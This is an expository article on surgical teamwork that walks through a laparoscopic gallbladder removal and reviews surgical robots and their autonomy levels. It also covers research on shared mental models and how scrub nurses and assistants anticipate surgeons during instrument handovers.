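# Team coordination and shared mental models in surgery, and what they require of collaborative surgical robots

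## Who works in an operating room, and what do surgical robots do there?

A surgical team usually has five core roles. The surgeon leads and does most of the cutting and stitching. The first assistant helps inside the operative field, for example by holding tissue or the camera. The scrub nurse (scrub technician in some countries) prepares the sterile instruments and passes them to the surgeon. The circulating nurse works outside the sterile area, fetching supplies and running equipment. The anaesthetist keeps the patient unconscious and stable.

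Members of such a team often act before anyone asks them to. A scrub nurse may hold the next instrument ready while the surgeon is still using the current one. Team members can do this partly because they have a shared mental model, meaning that their knowledge of the task and the team is similar enough for them to expect the same things. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review of the field, reports that scrub nurses adjust what they anticipate to the individual surgeon.

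Robots have worked in operating rooms since the 1990s, almost always under a clinician's direct control. A collaborative surgical robot, by contrast, acts on its own while working beside people on a shared task. A routine operation is the easiest place to see what such a robot would have to fit into.

### One gallbladder removal

Surgeons usually remove a diseased gallbladder through a few small cuts, using a camera and long, thin instruments. This operation, called laparoscopic cholecystectomy, is very common, though estimates differ. StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, gives about 300,000 gallbladder removals of all kinds a year in the United States. *First human surgery using a surgical assistance robotics device for laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (Cadière, Himpens and colleagues, 2023) gives about 700,000 for laparoscopic removals alone.

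Work starts before the patient arrives. The *Laparoscopy preparation and troubleshooting guide* from SAGES, a US society of keyhole surgeons, has the circulating nurse check that the table tilts, the monitors work and a spare gas tank is at hand. The scrub nurse tests the jaws of the instruments and looks through the camera for clarity. The two nurses then count instruments, sponges and needles, so that nothing is left in the patient. Campbell, in *OR Setup for a Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy (South College, Knoxville, TN)*, demonstrates how to count so that the circulating nurse can see each item. Neither nurse can do this job alone, because only the scrub nurse may touch the sterile table and only the circulating nurse may leave it.

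The spoken briefing follows the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. In the WHO manual (2009), one coordinator, often the circulating nurse, leads three pauses and can stop the team from continuing until each is complete. In the first pause, before anaesthesia, the coordinator confirms identity, procedure, site and consent with the patient, then asks the anaesthetist about allergies, a difficult airway and the risk of losing more than half a litre of blood. Surgeons do not always tell the anaesthetist about the risk of blood loss, so an anaesthetist who does not know it should ask.

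Once the patient is asleep, the circulating nurse attaches the electrode pad that the electric cutting tools need. The scrub nurse passes cables and tubes out of the sterile field, and the circulating nurse plugs them in. The team pauses for the second time just before the first cut, and everyone states their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps, the expected duration and the likely blood loss, the anaesthetist raises any concerns about the patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment.

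The surgeon then fills the abdomen with carbon dioxide to make room to work, and from this point the surgeon's and anaesthetist's work depend closely on each other. The gas pushes the diaphragm up and collapses the base of the lungs. *Secrets of safe laparoscopic surgery* explains that the anaesthetist can compensate with faster ventilation and a little pressure at the end of each breath. The team also tilts the patient head-up so that other organs fall away from the gallbladder, and *Do Small Incisions Need Only Minimal Anesthesia?* warns that this can reduce the blood returning to the heart. Some patients react badly to the gas. Heyba, Khalil and Elkenany (2020), in *Severe Intraoperative Bradycardia during Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy due to Rapid Peritoneal Insufflation*, describe a woman whose heart slowed severely as soon as the gas went in. The team stopped the gas, let it out of her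 abdomen, gave atropine and began resuscitation, and she was stable within a minute.

The surgeon also depends on the nurse and the anaesthetist. SAGES lists an empty gas tank, a leaking port and insufficient muscle relaxation among the possible reasons an abdomen will not stay inflated. The circulating nurse can change the tank, but only the anaesthetist can relax the patient's muscles further.

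With the camera and instruments in place, the surgeon depends on the first assistant for the view and the exposure of the tissue. The assistant aims the camera and helps hold the gallbladder up towards the patient's right shoulder, which opens the small triangle where its duct and artery run. The assistant's position varies, so a newcomer, human or machine, has to learn the local arrangement. StatPearls puts the assistant across the table from the surgeon, while in *Three-port versus four-port laparoscopic cholecystectomy in acute and chronic cholecystitis* the camera holder stands on the surgeon's side.

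Next comes the dangerous part. Before cutting anything, the surgeon must reach what surgeons call the critical view of safety, which has three conditions:

- no fat or fibrous tissue remains in the triangle;
- only two tubes enter the gallbladder;
- the lower third of the gallbladder is free of the liver.

During this work the assistant keeps the tension and the picture steady, and the scrub nurse hands over dissectors and the cautery hook, then the clip applier and scissors. If the surgeon wants an X-ray of the bile ducts, the scrub nurse prepares the dye and clears it of air bubbles because, according to Campbell, a bubble can look like a stone on the image. The surgeon's judgement therefore depends on how well the nurse prepared the syringe. Mistakes here are rare but serious. According to StatPearls, the bile duct is injured in about 0.6% of operations, and injuries that need reconstructive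 surgery occur in about 0.13%.

After clipping and dividing the duct and artery, the surgeon peels the gallbladder off the liver. The team then lowers the gas pressure for about two minutes, because high pressure can hide a bleeding vein. Next, the surgeon removes the gallbladder in a bag. Unclear anatomy may force a change to open surgery at any point, so *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Komoroski, 2023) advises nurses to have the larger instruments and retractors available from the start.

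The third pause comes around wound closure, before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms aloud which operation the team performed and that the counts are complete, then reads out the specimen label. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse then discuss their concerns about the patient's recovery.

### Which of these jobs robots have taken on

Teleoperated robots replace the surgeon's hands at the table. With da Vinci, the best-known system, the surgeon sits at a console and moves controls, and robotic arms over the patient reproduce the movements at a smaller scale and without tremor. The robot also takes over some of the assistant's work, because the surgeon controls the camera and three instruments from the console. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, describes da Vinci as a device with which the surgeon controls every movement.

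With guided bone-cutting systems such as Mako, used for knee and hip replacement, the surgeon stays at the table and holds the tool. Software uses scans and a surgical plan to guide the robotic arm, which resists when the tool reaches the edge of the planned cut. This changes the precision of the surgeon's work far more than it changes anyone else's work.

Camera and instrument holders are the oldest group of surgical robots, and their work is the closest to the first assistant's. In 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first surgical robot, a camera holder called AESOP. SoloAssist, a later example, is a motorised camera arm that the surgeon steers by joystick or voice.

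Maestro, from the French company Moon Surgical, has two arms, typically one for the camera and one for an instrument that holds tissue back. According to the company's summary in the clearance file from FDA (2024), the surgeon grasps an instrument and moves it freely while motors cancel its weight. When the surgeon lets go, the arm holds it in place. Coloured lights and a short vibration mark the change from moving to holding, and brakes lock the arm if a fault occurs. A later clearance, FDA (2025), added ScoPilot, an optional function in which the camera follows the tip of an instrument the surgeon has selected.

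Some evidence suggests that steadier assistance matters. Azagury, Mercoli and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of a collaborative robotic platform in laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, compared 79 gallbladder removals using the Maestro robot with the 79 that the same two surgeons had done just before it arrived. The average time was 29 minutes in both groups, but the standard deviation fell from 15.5 minutes to 10.1. A few very long operations caused much of the earlier spread. The study was not randomised and did not formally grade the difficulty of the operations, so the robot may not explain all of the reduction.

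Azagury and colleagues use "collaborative" in a narrower sense, applying it to Maestro because the surgeon stays at the bedside and commands the arms directly. Most of the time, Maestro moves only when someone pushes it. ScoPilot is a borderline case because the surgeon switches it on, but the software then works out the camera's path.

Autonomous surgical assistants, which are still experimental, would fully meet the definition of a collaborative surgical robot. They choose and carry out supporting actions themselves, such as picking the next instrument or pulling tissue aside, while a human surgeon leads the operation.

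### Levels of autonomy

The usual scale for grading these machines comes from the editorial *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), which adapted the idea from self-driving cars. Its six levels describe how much a person still has to do. The editorial's example for Level 3 is a prosthetic leg, so the surgical example below comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024).

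| Level | What the person does | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Commands every movement | da Vinci arms reproduce the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1: robot assistance | Keeps continuous control while the robot guides or steadies | Mako resists when the tool reaches the planned boundary |
| 2: task autonomy | Starts one task, watches, and steps in if needed | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go and the robot sews it |
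| 3: conditional autonomy | Selects or approves a plan that the system has generated | TSolution One plans a joint replacement and mills the bone while the surgeon watches |
| 4: high autonomy | Supervises while the robot makes medical decisions | A "robotic resident" operates under a senior surgeon (hypothetical) |
| 5: full autonomy | Nothing | A robot performs whole operations alone (hypothetical) |

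The step from Level 1 to Level 2 matters most for a robotic assistant. Up to Level 1, the robot stops when the surgeon's hand stops, but from Level 2 on, it continues after the surgeon's start signal even if the surgeon's attention is elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues screened nearly 38,000 FDA records from 2015 to 2023 and found 49 surgical robots. They placed 42 at Level 1 of autonomy, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3, with none higher. Of the three Level 3 robots, one mills bone, one guides prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles.

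Authors use the scale differently, so levels from different papers may not be comparable. Lee and colleagues start at Level 1, so they place da Vinci there rather than at Level 0. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, rates supervised bone milling as Level 4, although the surgeon approves the plan and watches throughout. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, summarised in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, separates four functions instead of giving a single number: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. For TSolution One, the machine generates and executes while the surgeon selects and monitors, which is more informative than a rating of Level 3 or 4.

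Both schemes describe how work is divided between one machine and its operator, but leave out whether the scrub nurse or the anaesthetist knows what the machine is about to do.

### Where practice stands in late 2026

The May 2026 review *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* concludes that, across the whole range of systems, robots in hospitals remain under clinicians' control, with limited automation of single tasks. Johnson & Johnson MedTech's *How do you create a robot that's part of a surgical team?* states that surgical robot design "isn't focused on task autonomy yet". Under the FDA clearance for Moon Surgical's ScoPilot, the surgeon stays in control of the camera's position, and the software that recognises instruments does not go on learning during use. Surgical Robotics Technology, a trade publication, reports that the FDA has since cleared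 a plan under which the company can release updated versions of ScoPilot.

Some machines work more independently. *Surgery 4.0* notes that lasers reshape the cornea and robotic systems deliver radiation to brain targets by running programmed sequences while a clinician supervises. In these cases, as in bone milling, the clinician settles the plan before the machine starts. A gallbladder is not a fixed target because it shifts with every pull, and the surgeon may change the plan after seeing the anatomy.

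A shared mental model might matter for a collaborative robot because the same movement can mean different things in different situations. If the surgeon withdraws the cautery hook when two clean tubes are in view, an experienced assistant expects the clip applier next and keeps everything still. If blood has just covered the view, the same movement probably means that suction comes next. Software that only follows the tip of the hook cannot tell these situations apart. The people in the room also need to be able to predict the robot. A surgeon about to place a clip beside the bile duct has to know that the arm holding the liver will not move.

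## What is a shared mental model, and do surgical teams have one?

Psychologists developed the idea of a shared mental model to explain why members of expert military teams could often coordinate their work without talking. In a 1990 conference paper, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that the members understood the work in compatible ways. They developed the idea with Converse in a 1993 book chapter. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) traces the term "mental model" to research on how people operate machines, where it meant the knowledge an operator uses to explain what a system is doing and predict what it will do next.

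The 1993 chapter also defined a shared mental model more fully, as knowledge that lets team members form accurate explanations and expectations of the task, and so coordinate with each other and adapt. The same two reviewers quote this definition in a companion paper, *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010). The definition requires accuracy, but researchers usually measure only whether members agree.

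A shared mental model is the overlap between the models that individual team members hold. This overlap can be large between two members and small between two others.

### Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team

The 1993 chapter listed four things team members need to know about: the equipment, the task, how the team interacts, and their teammates. Later researchers merged these into knowledge of the task and knowledge of the team.

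Surgeons sometimes X-ray the bile ducts during gallbladder removal, which involves both task knowledge and team knowledge. Task knowledge includes knowing that the surgeon must find the right duct before injecting dye, and that the dye must be free of air bubbles. Team knowledge includes knowing who fills the syringe, who brings in the X-ray machine, and whether today's scrub nurse has done this before.

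*The concept of shared mental models in healthcare collaboration* (McComb and Simpson, 2014) identifies four attributes of shared mental models, which *Contextualizing the tone of the operating room in practice* (Lia, Hammond Mobilio and colleagues, 2023) applies to surgery. Content is what the knowledge is about. Similarity is how closely the members' knowledge matches, and accuracy is how well it fits the facts. Dynamics is how the team updates its knowledge as the situation changes. If an X-ray shows an unexpected stone, the team's shared plan is out of date, and at first only the people looking at the image know it. Lia and colleagues suggest that a sudden change in the room's mood can prompt staff who cannot see the operative field to find out what has happened.

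### Three neighbouring ideas

Three other terms describe related parts of teamwork, and the same X-ray example shows how they differ. Suppose the surgeon cannot tell which of two tubes is the gallbladder's duct. The surgeon and the scrub nurse both knew before the patient arrived that unclear anatomy may call for an X-ray and that an X-ray needs dye, and that knowledge is part of their shared mental model.

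Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. A nurse who sees on the monitor that the surgeon has stopped cutting and keeps returning to the same spot may realise that an X-ray is coming. Another nurse with the same knowledge of the procedure may miss these signs while counting sponges.

Common ground is what people know, and know that the others know, at a given moment. The surgeon and the nurse may both expect an X-ray, but neither can be sure the other expects it until the surgeon asks for the dye and the nurse repeats the request. After that, the surgeon can plan around the nurse's next action.

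Transactive memory means knowing who knows what. A surgeon who doesn't know how to set up the X-ray machine can still get a good image quickly by knowing whom to ask. Here the team benefits from its members knowing different things, provided they know who knows what.

A robot could have a complete description of the operation in its software and still lack the other three. It might not detect that the surgeon has paused, the team might not know whether it has detected the pause, and they might not know which decisions to leave to it.

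### How researchers measure a shared mental model

Measuring a shared mental model takes up to three steps. Researchers find out what each team member knows, work out how that person organises the knowledge, and calculate how closely the members' mental models match. About half of the studies in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* skipped the second step.

In card sorting, each team member arranges cards that name tasks, usually in the order the team should do them. This is quick, and the results are easy to compare. Concept ratings take longer because each member rates how closely every pair of concepts is related, for example "unclear anatomy" and "X-ray", and ten concepts make 45 pairs. Software then turns each person's ratings into a network of links and compares the networks.

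Surveys ask team members to answer factual questions or rate statements about the task and the team. They cost little to run, but five people can all agree with the statement "we understand each other's roles" while having different ideas of what those roles are.

Behavioural markers are actions that trained observers look for and score, often when rating non-technical skills such as communication and leadership. If a nurse holds out the syringe before the surgeon asks, an observer may infer a shared model, but the nurse may have overheard the surgeon talking to the anaesthetist. *Team cognition in healthcare simulation*, a 2025 review, criticises simulation research for often relying on such indirect and imprecise measures.

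In an invented example of card sorting, a surgeon and a scrub nurse each put five tasks in order and name the person responsible for making sure each one happens.

| Task | Surgeon's order | Nurse's order | Responsible, according to the surgeon | Responsible, according to the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear the triangle | 1 | 1 | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| B: confirm the critical view | 2 | 3 | Surgeon | Surgeon |
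| C: check the dye for bubbles | 3 | 2 | Scrub nurse | Surgeon |
| D: take the X-ray | 4 | 4 | Circulating nurse | Surgeon |
| E: clip and divide the duct | 5 | 5 | Surgeon | Surgeon |

The surgeon puts five tasks in the order A B C D E, and the nurse puts them in the order A C B D E. Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orders match, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a task's positions in the two orders and n is the number of tasks. B and C each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

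The surgeon and nurse agree closely on the order of the tasks, and their one difference is harmless because the nurse only wants to prepare the dye early. But they agree on who is responsible for only three of the five tasks. Each expects the other to check for bubbles, so possibly nobody will.

Now suppose both members put clipping and dividing the duct second, before anyone has confirmed the critical view, and agree completely on who is responsible for what. They both give the order A E B C D, so their correlation with each other is 1.0, and a study that measures only similarity would give them the highest possible score. But their correlation with the correct order is only 0.4, and they are about to cut a tube that they have not properly identified. Their agreement makes the error harder to catch, because nothing that happens will surprise either of them.

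### What surgical teams agree on

The most direct test in surgery so far is an Auckland study, *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members* (2016), in which Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues recruited 20 complete teams from two teaching hospitals. Each team had six members who worked together from time to time: a senior and a junior surgeon, an anaesthetist, an anaesthetic technician and two nurses.

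The teams carried out two simulated emergency operations on the abdomen, one for a stab wound and one for a perforated organ. Before each, members read a case summary and then sorted 20 task cards on separate computers, without discussion. They also chose which subteam (surgery, anaesthesia or nursing) was primarily responsible for ensuring that each task was done.

To score similarity on task order, the researchers divided the difference between the positions two members gave a task by 19, the largest possible difference, and subtracted the result from one. The average across all pairs and tasks was 87%. For responsibility, a pair scored one if they named the same subteam and zero if they did not, and the average was 70%. Everyone agreed that the surgeons were responsible for the first cut, but agreement on responsibility averaged only 51% for half of the tasks.

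The 87% for order is less impressive than it looks, because two people who put 20 cards in random order would score about 65% on this formula. Two people choosing at random among three subteams would agree on responsibility about 33% of the time. Measured from these chance levels, the teams got 63% of the way to perfect agreement on order and 55% of the way on responsibility, a much narrower gap than the one between the raw scores.

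One task, telling the intensive care unit about the stabbed patient, scored below the random level for order. Similarity was only 57%, because most surgeons put this task near the start, while most nurses and anaesthesia staff put it in the second half. Both views are reasonable, but a team whose members disagree on this could have a patient ready to leave the operating room with no intensive care bed ready.

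The sharpest disputes about responsibility were over these tasks:

- **Positioning the patient.** Agreement was 38% in one case and 39% in the other. Each subteam most often named itself: 90% of surgeons' answers, 58% of nurses' and 53% of anaesthesia staff's.
- **Confirming blood loss.** Agreement was 39% in both cases. Most anaesthesia staff named their own subteam, while the surgeons were split mainly between themselves and anaesthesia.
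- **Briefing the recovery staff.** Anaesthesia staff and surgeons mostly named anaesthesia, but two-thirds of the nurses' answers named nursing.

Each subteam considered about half of all the tasks its own, so together they claimed more tasks than there were. Overlapping claims can be a safeguard, because a second person may notice what the first forgets, but they can also leave a task undone if each person assumes someone else is doing it.

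Nurses and surgeons may well need to learn about each other's roles, but professional boundaries explain only part of this disagreement. Pairs from the same subteam agreed on responsibility 72% to 78% of the time on average, compared with 69% to 72% for all pairs in the team. In the perforation case, even the senior and junior surgeon in a team named the same subteam as responsible for antibiotics only 37% of the time.

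The method probably exaggerated some disagreements, because participants had to name a single subteam even when they thought a task was a joint responsibility. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues also measured the mental models only before the operation, and did not test whether the models were accurate or whether teams that agreed more performed better.

In a later Dutch study, *Team- and task-related knowledge in shared mental models in operating room teams*, Verhoeff, Janssen and colleagues (2023) asked similar questions in a survey of staff at one academic hospital and two regional ones in autumn 2019. About 500 people received the questionnaire and 106 completed it: 39 anaesthetists, 30 anaesthesia assistants, 26 operation assistants (who do the work of scrub and circulating nurses) and 11 surgeons.

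The first part tested what the members of each profession knew about the others' training and daily work. Respondents answered around 90% of the questions about their own profession correctly. The rest of the table was lopsided:

| Questions about | Operation assistants' score | Anaesthesia assistants' score | Surgeons' score | Anaesthetists' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation assistants | 92% | 91% | 71% | 77% |
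| Anaesthesia assistants | 82% | 89% | 65% | 78% |
| Surgeons | 83% | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| Anaesthetists | 66% | 75% | 76% | 91% |

Everyone knew the surgeons' work fairly well, but the surgeons knew the least about both groups of assistants. The surgeons' column is a rough estimate because it comes from only 11 surgeons across several specialties. The pattern is still worrying, because the surgeon leads the operation and has to judge what the others can do.

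In the final part, respondents ranked the four professions by responsibility for each of 23 tasks. They largely agreed about surgical instruments, sterility and the pause before the first cut. They disagreed most about the machine that collects and returns a patient's own blood, cancelling operations and, again, positioning the patient.

Verhoeff and colleagues surveyed individuals, not teams, so their results show how professions differ on average but not whether the members of any particular team agree. The one-in-five response rate may also have favoured people who care about teamwork. Even so, two studies in different countries, with different methods, both found confusion over positioning, a task that matters to several people in the room. In a gallbladder removal, for example, the tilt that helps the surgeon can cause problems for the anaesthetist.

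Surgical teams seem to share a good model of the main sequence of an operation and of tasks that clearly belong to one profession. They share much less understanding of tasks that fall between professions. Designers of a robotic assistant may therefore have no single team model to copy. For example, if a robot needs someone to confirm the table's position before it moves, these studies do not establish whom it should ask.

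### Do teams that share more perform better?

Evidence on how shared mental models relate to team performance comes mostly from outside surgery. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 65 studies of 3,738 teams, including military, business and student teams. They counted both shared mental models and transactive memory as "team cognition". Its correlation with performance was 0.38, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in performance between teams.

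Two later analyses both found a slightly lower correlation of 0.35. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) expanded the collection to 128 studies, and *Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021) used 107. The 2017 figure for performance also came from 107 results, so the 2021 paper probably reanalyses much the same evidence and should not count as independent confirmation.

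A correlation of 0.35 is respectable for research on teams, but it does not prove that sharing knowledge causes good performance. Teams that work well together also learn more about each other, so shared knowledge and performance probably improve each other. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus tried to separate the effect of team cognition from the effects of members' attachment to the team and their behaviour towards each other. Attachment and behaviour explained 11.6% of the variation in performance, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4%. In the 2017 update, the gain from adding cognition was about 5 percentage points.

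The correlation also depended on how researchers measured performance. In the 2010 data, it was 0.44 when people rated the team's performance but 0.31 for objective measures such as a simulation score. Raters may give teams some credit for looking coordinated. This is a particular risk in surgery, where a quiet, smooth operation is pleasant to watch whether or not the patient does better, so the effect on patients needs separate evidence.

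It is unclear whether the average applies to operating rooms. Niler and colleagues found correlations from 0.22 to 0.42, depending on the type of team. They explain this range by arguing that shared knowledge matters most when little else holds a team together. If so, surgical teams should depend on it less than average, because the surgeon has clear authority. But surgical teams also rely heavily on outsiders such as the blood bank and intensive care, and the correlation for teams that depend on outsiders was 0.41. A history of working together made no meaningful difference to the correlation, which is relevant to surgery because team members change often.

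### Is the idea too vague, and is sameness the right goal?

One objection is that researchers use the same name for different things. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues note that the 2010 review found more than 50 terms for team cognition. In health care, *Getting Us All on the Same Page*, a 2021 review of acute care teams, reports that earlier reviews found the concept poorly defined. *Understanding teamwork in rapidly deployed interprofessional teams in intensive and acute care* reports that most of the health-care evidence comes from teams of a single profession. Such teams are a poor guide to the operating room, where three or more professions work together.

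The choice of method can change the result. In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, which pooled 23 studies, the link between shared models and team process (how members plan, coordinate and back each other up) varied sharply:

| How researchers drew out the models | Number of studies | Correlation with team process |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ratings | 6 | 0.27 |
| Card sorting or concept maps | 3 | 0.17 |
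| Questionnaires | 5 | −0.05 |

These groups of studies are small, and the questionnaire results were especially scattered. The pattern still makes sense, because a questionnaire can measure how much people know or believe without measuring how they connect it. Shared models were positively related to performance whichever method researchers used, so the objection weakens claims about how sharing helps more than it weakens the claim that sharing and performance are related. It is also a reason to give the Auckland card sort more weight than the Dutch questionnaire.

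Despite these problems, writers on health care still treat the idea as settled. In *Operationalizing interprofessional collaborative practice*, Kakati, Christiansen and Reed (2026) analyse 43 articles, including McComb and Simpson's, and list a shared mental model among the preconditions for good collaboration. This kind of analysis clarifies how writers use a term, but it cannot show that teams need a shared mental model.

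A deeper objection is that teams exist because their members know different things. An anaesthetist who spent years learning what the surgeon knows would be no better at anaesthesia. The 2010 evidence favoured this view. Transactive memory correlated with performance at 0.44, compared with 0.32 for shared mental models. The gap was wider for action teams (0.47 against 0.25), the category in which DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus place operating-room teams.

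The 2017 update reversed the overall order, with 0.39 for shared models and 0.29 for transactive memory. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that work had changed, because more specialised and scattered teams may need a stronger common understanding of the goal. Measurement is at least as likely an explanation. Researchers often measure transactive memory with a rating survey and shared models by comparing members' answers, so the difference between the two results may partly reflect the methods. Only four of the original 65 studies had measured both in the same teams. The update did not repeat the comparison for action teams, so neither ranking is a safe guide for surgery.

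The two kinds of knowledge also depend on each other. Knowing that the anaesthetist is the expert on blood pressure helps only if the surgeon also knows that filling the abdomen with gas can disturb it, and says when the gas is going in. The surgeon and anaesthetist need to share a small set of facts about where their work meets: what happens next, who is responsible for it, and what should make them stop. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* similarly argues that complete overlap may be neither necessary nor ideal. Verhoeff and colleagues warn that too much similarity can discourage critical thinking.

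Nobody has established how much team members' mental models need to overlap. Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues could not say what score on their test a safe team should reach. For a robotic arm that holds the liver out of the way, the necessary overlap could be quite small. Its software would need to have the same order of steps as the surgeon, but no model of anaesthetic drugs. Everyone at the table would also need to agree on who may tell the arm to let go.

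## How do team members anticipate one another during an operation?

A scrub nurse who knows the steps of a gallbladder removal can tell that the surgeon will soon need clips, but not exactly when. To hand them over at the right moment, the nurse must also watch what the surgeon is doing. Researchers use the term "implicit coordination" for adjusting to what others will need before anyone asks.

Video studies have examined anticipation most closely in instrument handover, when one team member passes an instrument to another. Svensson, Heath and Luff (2007), in *Instrumental action*, analysed individual handovers in detail and found that nurses begin the work before they reach out to pass an instrument. They prepare the instruments, lay them out in the expected order of use, and rearrange them when the operation takes another course.

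### One handover, step by step

Suppose the surgeon has just cleared the triangle with the cautery hook and is about to clip the gallbladder's duct.

| Step | What the scrub nurse does | What the step mostly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stage | Sees two clean tubes on the monitor and expects clips next | Knowledge of the procedure |
| Notice the request | Sees the surgeon draw back the hook and open a hand | Cues of the moment |
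| Choose and orient the tool | Loads the clips this surgeon prefers and turns the handle towards the correct hand | Knowledge of this surgeon |
| Time its arrival | Brings the applier to the hand as the hook comes out | Cues of the moment |
| Release it | Lets go on feeling the surgeon's grip | Cues of the moment |
| Take back the old tool | Receives the hook, cleans it and puts it where it will be needed next | Knowledge of the procedure |

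In *Thinking ahead of the surgeon*, Mitchell, Flin and colleagues (2011) interviewed 25 experienced scrub nurses and nine consultant surgeons from four Scottish hospitals about what a scrub nurse needs to work safely and well. They identified situation awareness, communication, teamwork, task management and coping with stress. Several of the same researchers helped develop a rating tool, which is described in a University of Aberdeen handbook, *Scrub Practitioners’ List of Intraoperative Non-Technical Skills (SPLINTS)* (2019). In the handbook's examples, a scrub nurse who anticipates well hands over instruments in the correct order and can predict a change of plan, such as a switch from keyhole to open surgery, while one who anticipates poorly waits for a predictable problem to arise before asking for the equipment to deal with it.

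Nurses can learn much of this before an operation. *Assisting during microsurgery*, an article for eye-surgery staff, describes drawing up a table for each common operation that lists the steps and the materials and instruments for each, and advises going through the next day's operations with the surgeon. This knowledge includes possible complications. According to *The importance of the perioperative nurse*, if vitreous, the gel that fills the eye, appears during a cataract operation, the nurse gets ready to help remove it without waiting for the surgeon to ask. The circulating nurse has to look further ahead than the scrub nurse, because fetching an item takes longer than passing it. *Team members’ reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* credits Mitchell and colleagues with the rule that a scrub nurse should think one step ahead and a circulating nurse two.

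The stage of the operation narrows the choice of the next instrument a good deal. *Robotic scrub nurse to anticipate surgical instruments* reports that software working from the camera's video correctly predicted about 72% of the instruments needed in gallbladder removals. To judge when to offer an instrument, nurses watch the surgeon's body. Some requests are obvious, such as the outstretched palm or pointed look that *Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics and communication for reflexive feedback* describes, but a nurse standing in the wrong place can easily miss others.

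Korkiakangas, Weldon and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse–surgeon object transfer*, observed 20 general operations at a UK teaching hospital, reviewed about 68 hours of video and analysed 225 minutes in detail. Handovers took less than a second when the scrub nurse stood close to the surgeon and followed the surgeon's movements, but longer than a second when the nurse stood further back and did not follow them. The comparison does not separate the effect of standing closer from that of watching, since a nurse who stands closer can also see more.

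A nurse who anticipates the next step may also move too soon. Heath and Luff (2021), in *Embodied action, projection, and institutional action*, found that routine tasks let people begin an action before it is needed, and that they then try to soften an action that may be premature. For example, a nurse can lift the scissors and hold them near the surgeon's hand without offering them. If the surgeon keeps dissecting, the nurse can lower them without interrupting. Pauses are especially hard to interpret in a teaching hospital because surgeons also stop to show trainees something, as Svensson, Luff and Heath describe in *Embedding instruction in practice* (2009).

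Choosing and orienting the tool depends more on who is operating. Royal Brompton and Harefield hospitals' *Joining a shift with theatre nurses* describes a ring binder that records which instruments each surgeon uses most, in which hand, and whether the surgeon likes silence or music. Even with such notes, the surgeon always asks for something that is not on the sheet, according to *Behind Closed Doors*, a column from AORN, the US association of operating-room nurses. The surgeon's handedness also matters, because a needle that the nurse has mounted for a right-handed surgeon points the wrong way for a left-handed one. *Left-Handed Cardiac Surgery Training* advises left-handed trainees to explain their needle and instrument directions to the scrub nurse before the operation and repeat them during it.

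A companion article, also called *Assisting during microsurgery*, explains how to hand the surgeon a tool without making them look up from the microscope. The nurse keeps their own fingers off the part the surgeon will hold, presents the tool at its working angle, like a pen, and touches the grip against the surgeon's thumb or index finger so the surgeon can feel when to take it. The nurse also uses touch to time the release, because the tool falls if they let go too early and the surgeon has to tug if they hold on too long. Heath (2018) stresses how technical these skills are, because the nurse must understand what the surgeon is about to do with the tool. Researchers usually class them as non-technical.

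How long a scrub nurse or technician holds a tool ready varies widely. *Deconstructing operative flow* tracked 44 exchanges in five keyhole operations for acid reflux, all by one expert surgeon with a dedicated team. On average, the scrub technician held the needle driver for 42 seconds before handing it over and the scissors for 21 seconds, but a curved dissector for only 0.7 seconds, which suggests that the technician had not expected the surgeon to need it. Some of the longer times were probably spent on preparation, such as mounting the needle. The surgeon waited 1.3 seconds on average, and the wait was not significantly related to how long the technician had held the tool. In a practised team, with the tool within arm's reach, a missed prediction causes very little delay.

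Returning the old tool is the step surgeons most easily skip. They may keep idle instruments within reach, a habit that *The patient as instrument stand* calls "hoarding". The nurse then cannot clean or reload the tool, and has one more place to check when counting instruments.

### The first assistant's continuous work

A handover takes seconds, but a first assistant may hold the same piece of tissue for much of the operation and has to keep adjusting. As the surgeon separates the gallbladder from the liver, each cut frees a little tissue and changes the tension, so the assistant alters the force and direction of the pull to keep the next layer open. An assistant holding the camera moves it in for fine work and draws it back when a new tool enters, so that the surgeon can see the tool arrive. When the surgeon sews a continuous stitch, the assistant keeps the thread tight enough that earlier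 loops do not loosen, but not so tight that it tears the tissue, and eases off as the surgeon pulls the next loop through.

Small lapses in camera work are hard on the surgeon. A surgical technologist writing in MIS Today notes that newer colleagues may take longer to clean a smeared lens and then struggle to find the same view again. Patkin complained in *Helping at Lap Surgery*, an older guide for assistants, that all surgeons knew the effects of poor camera work but nobody had measured them.

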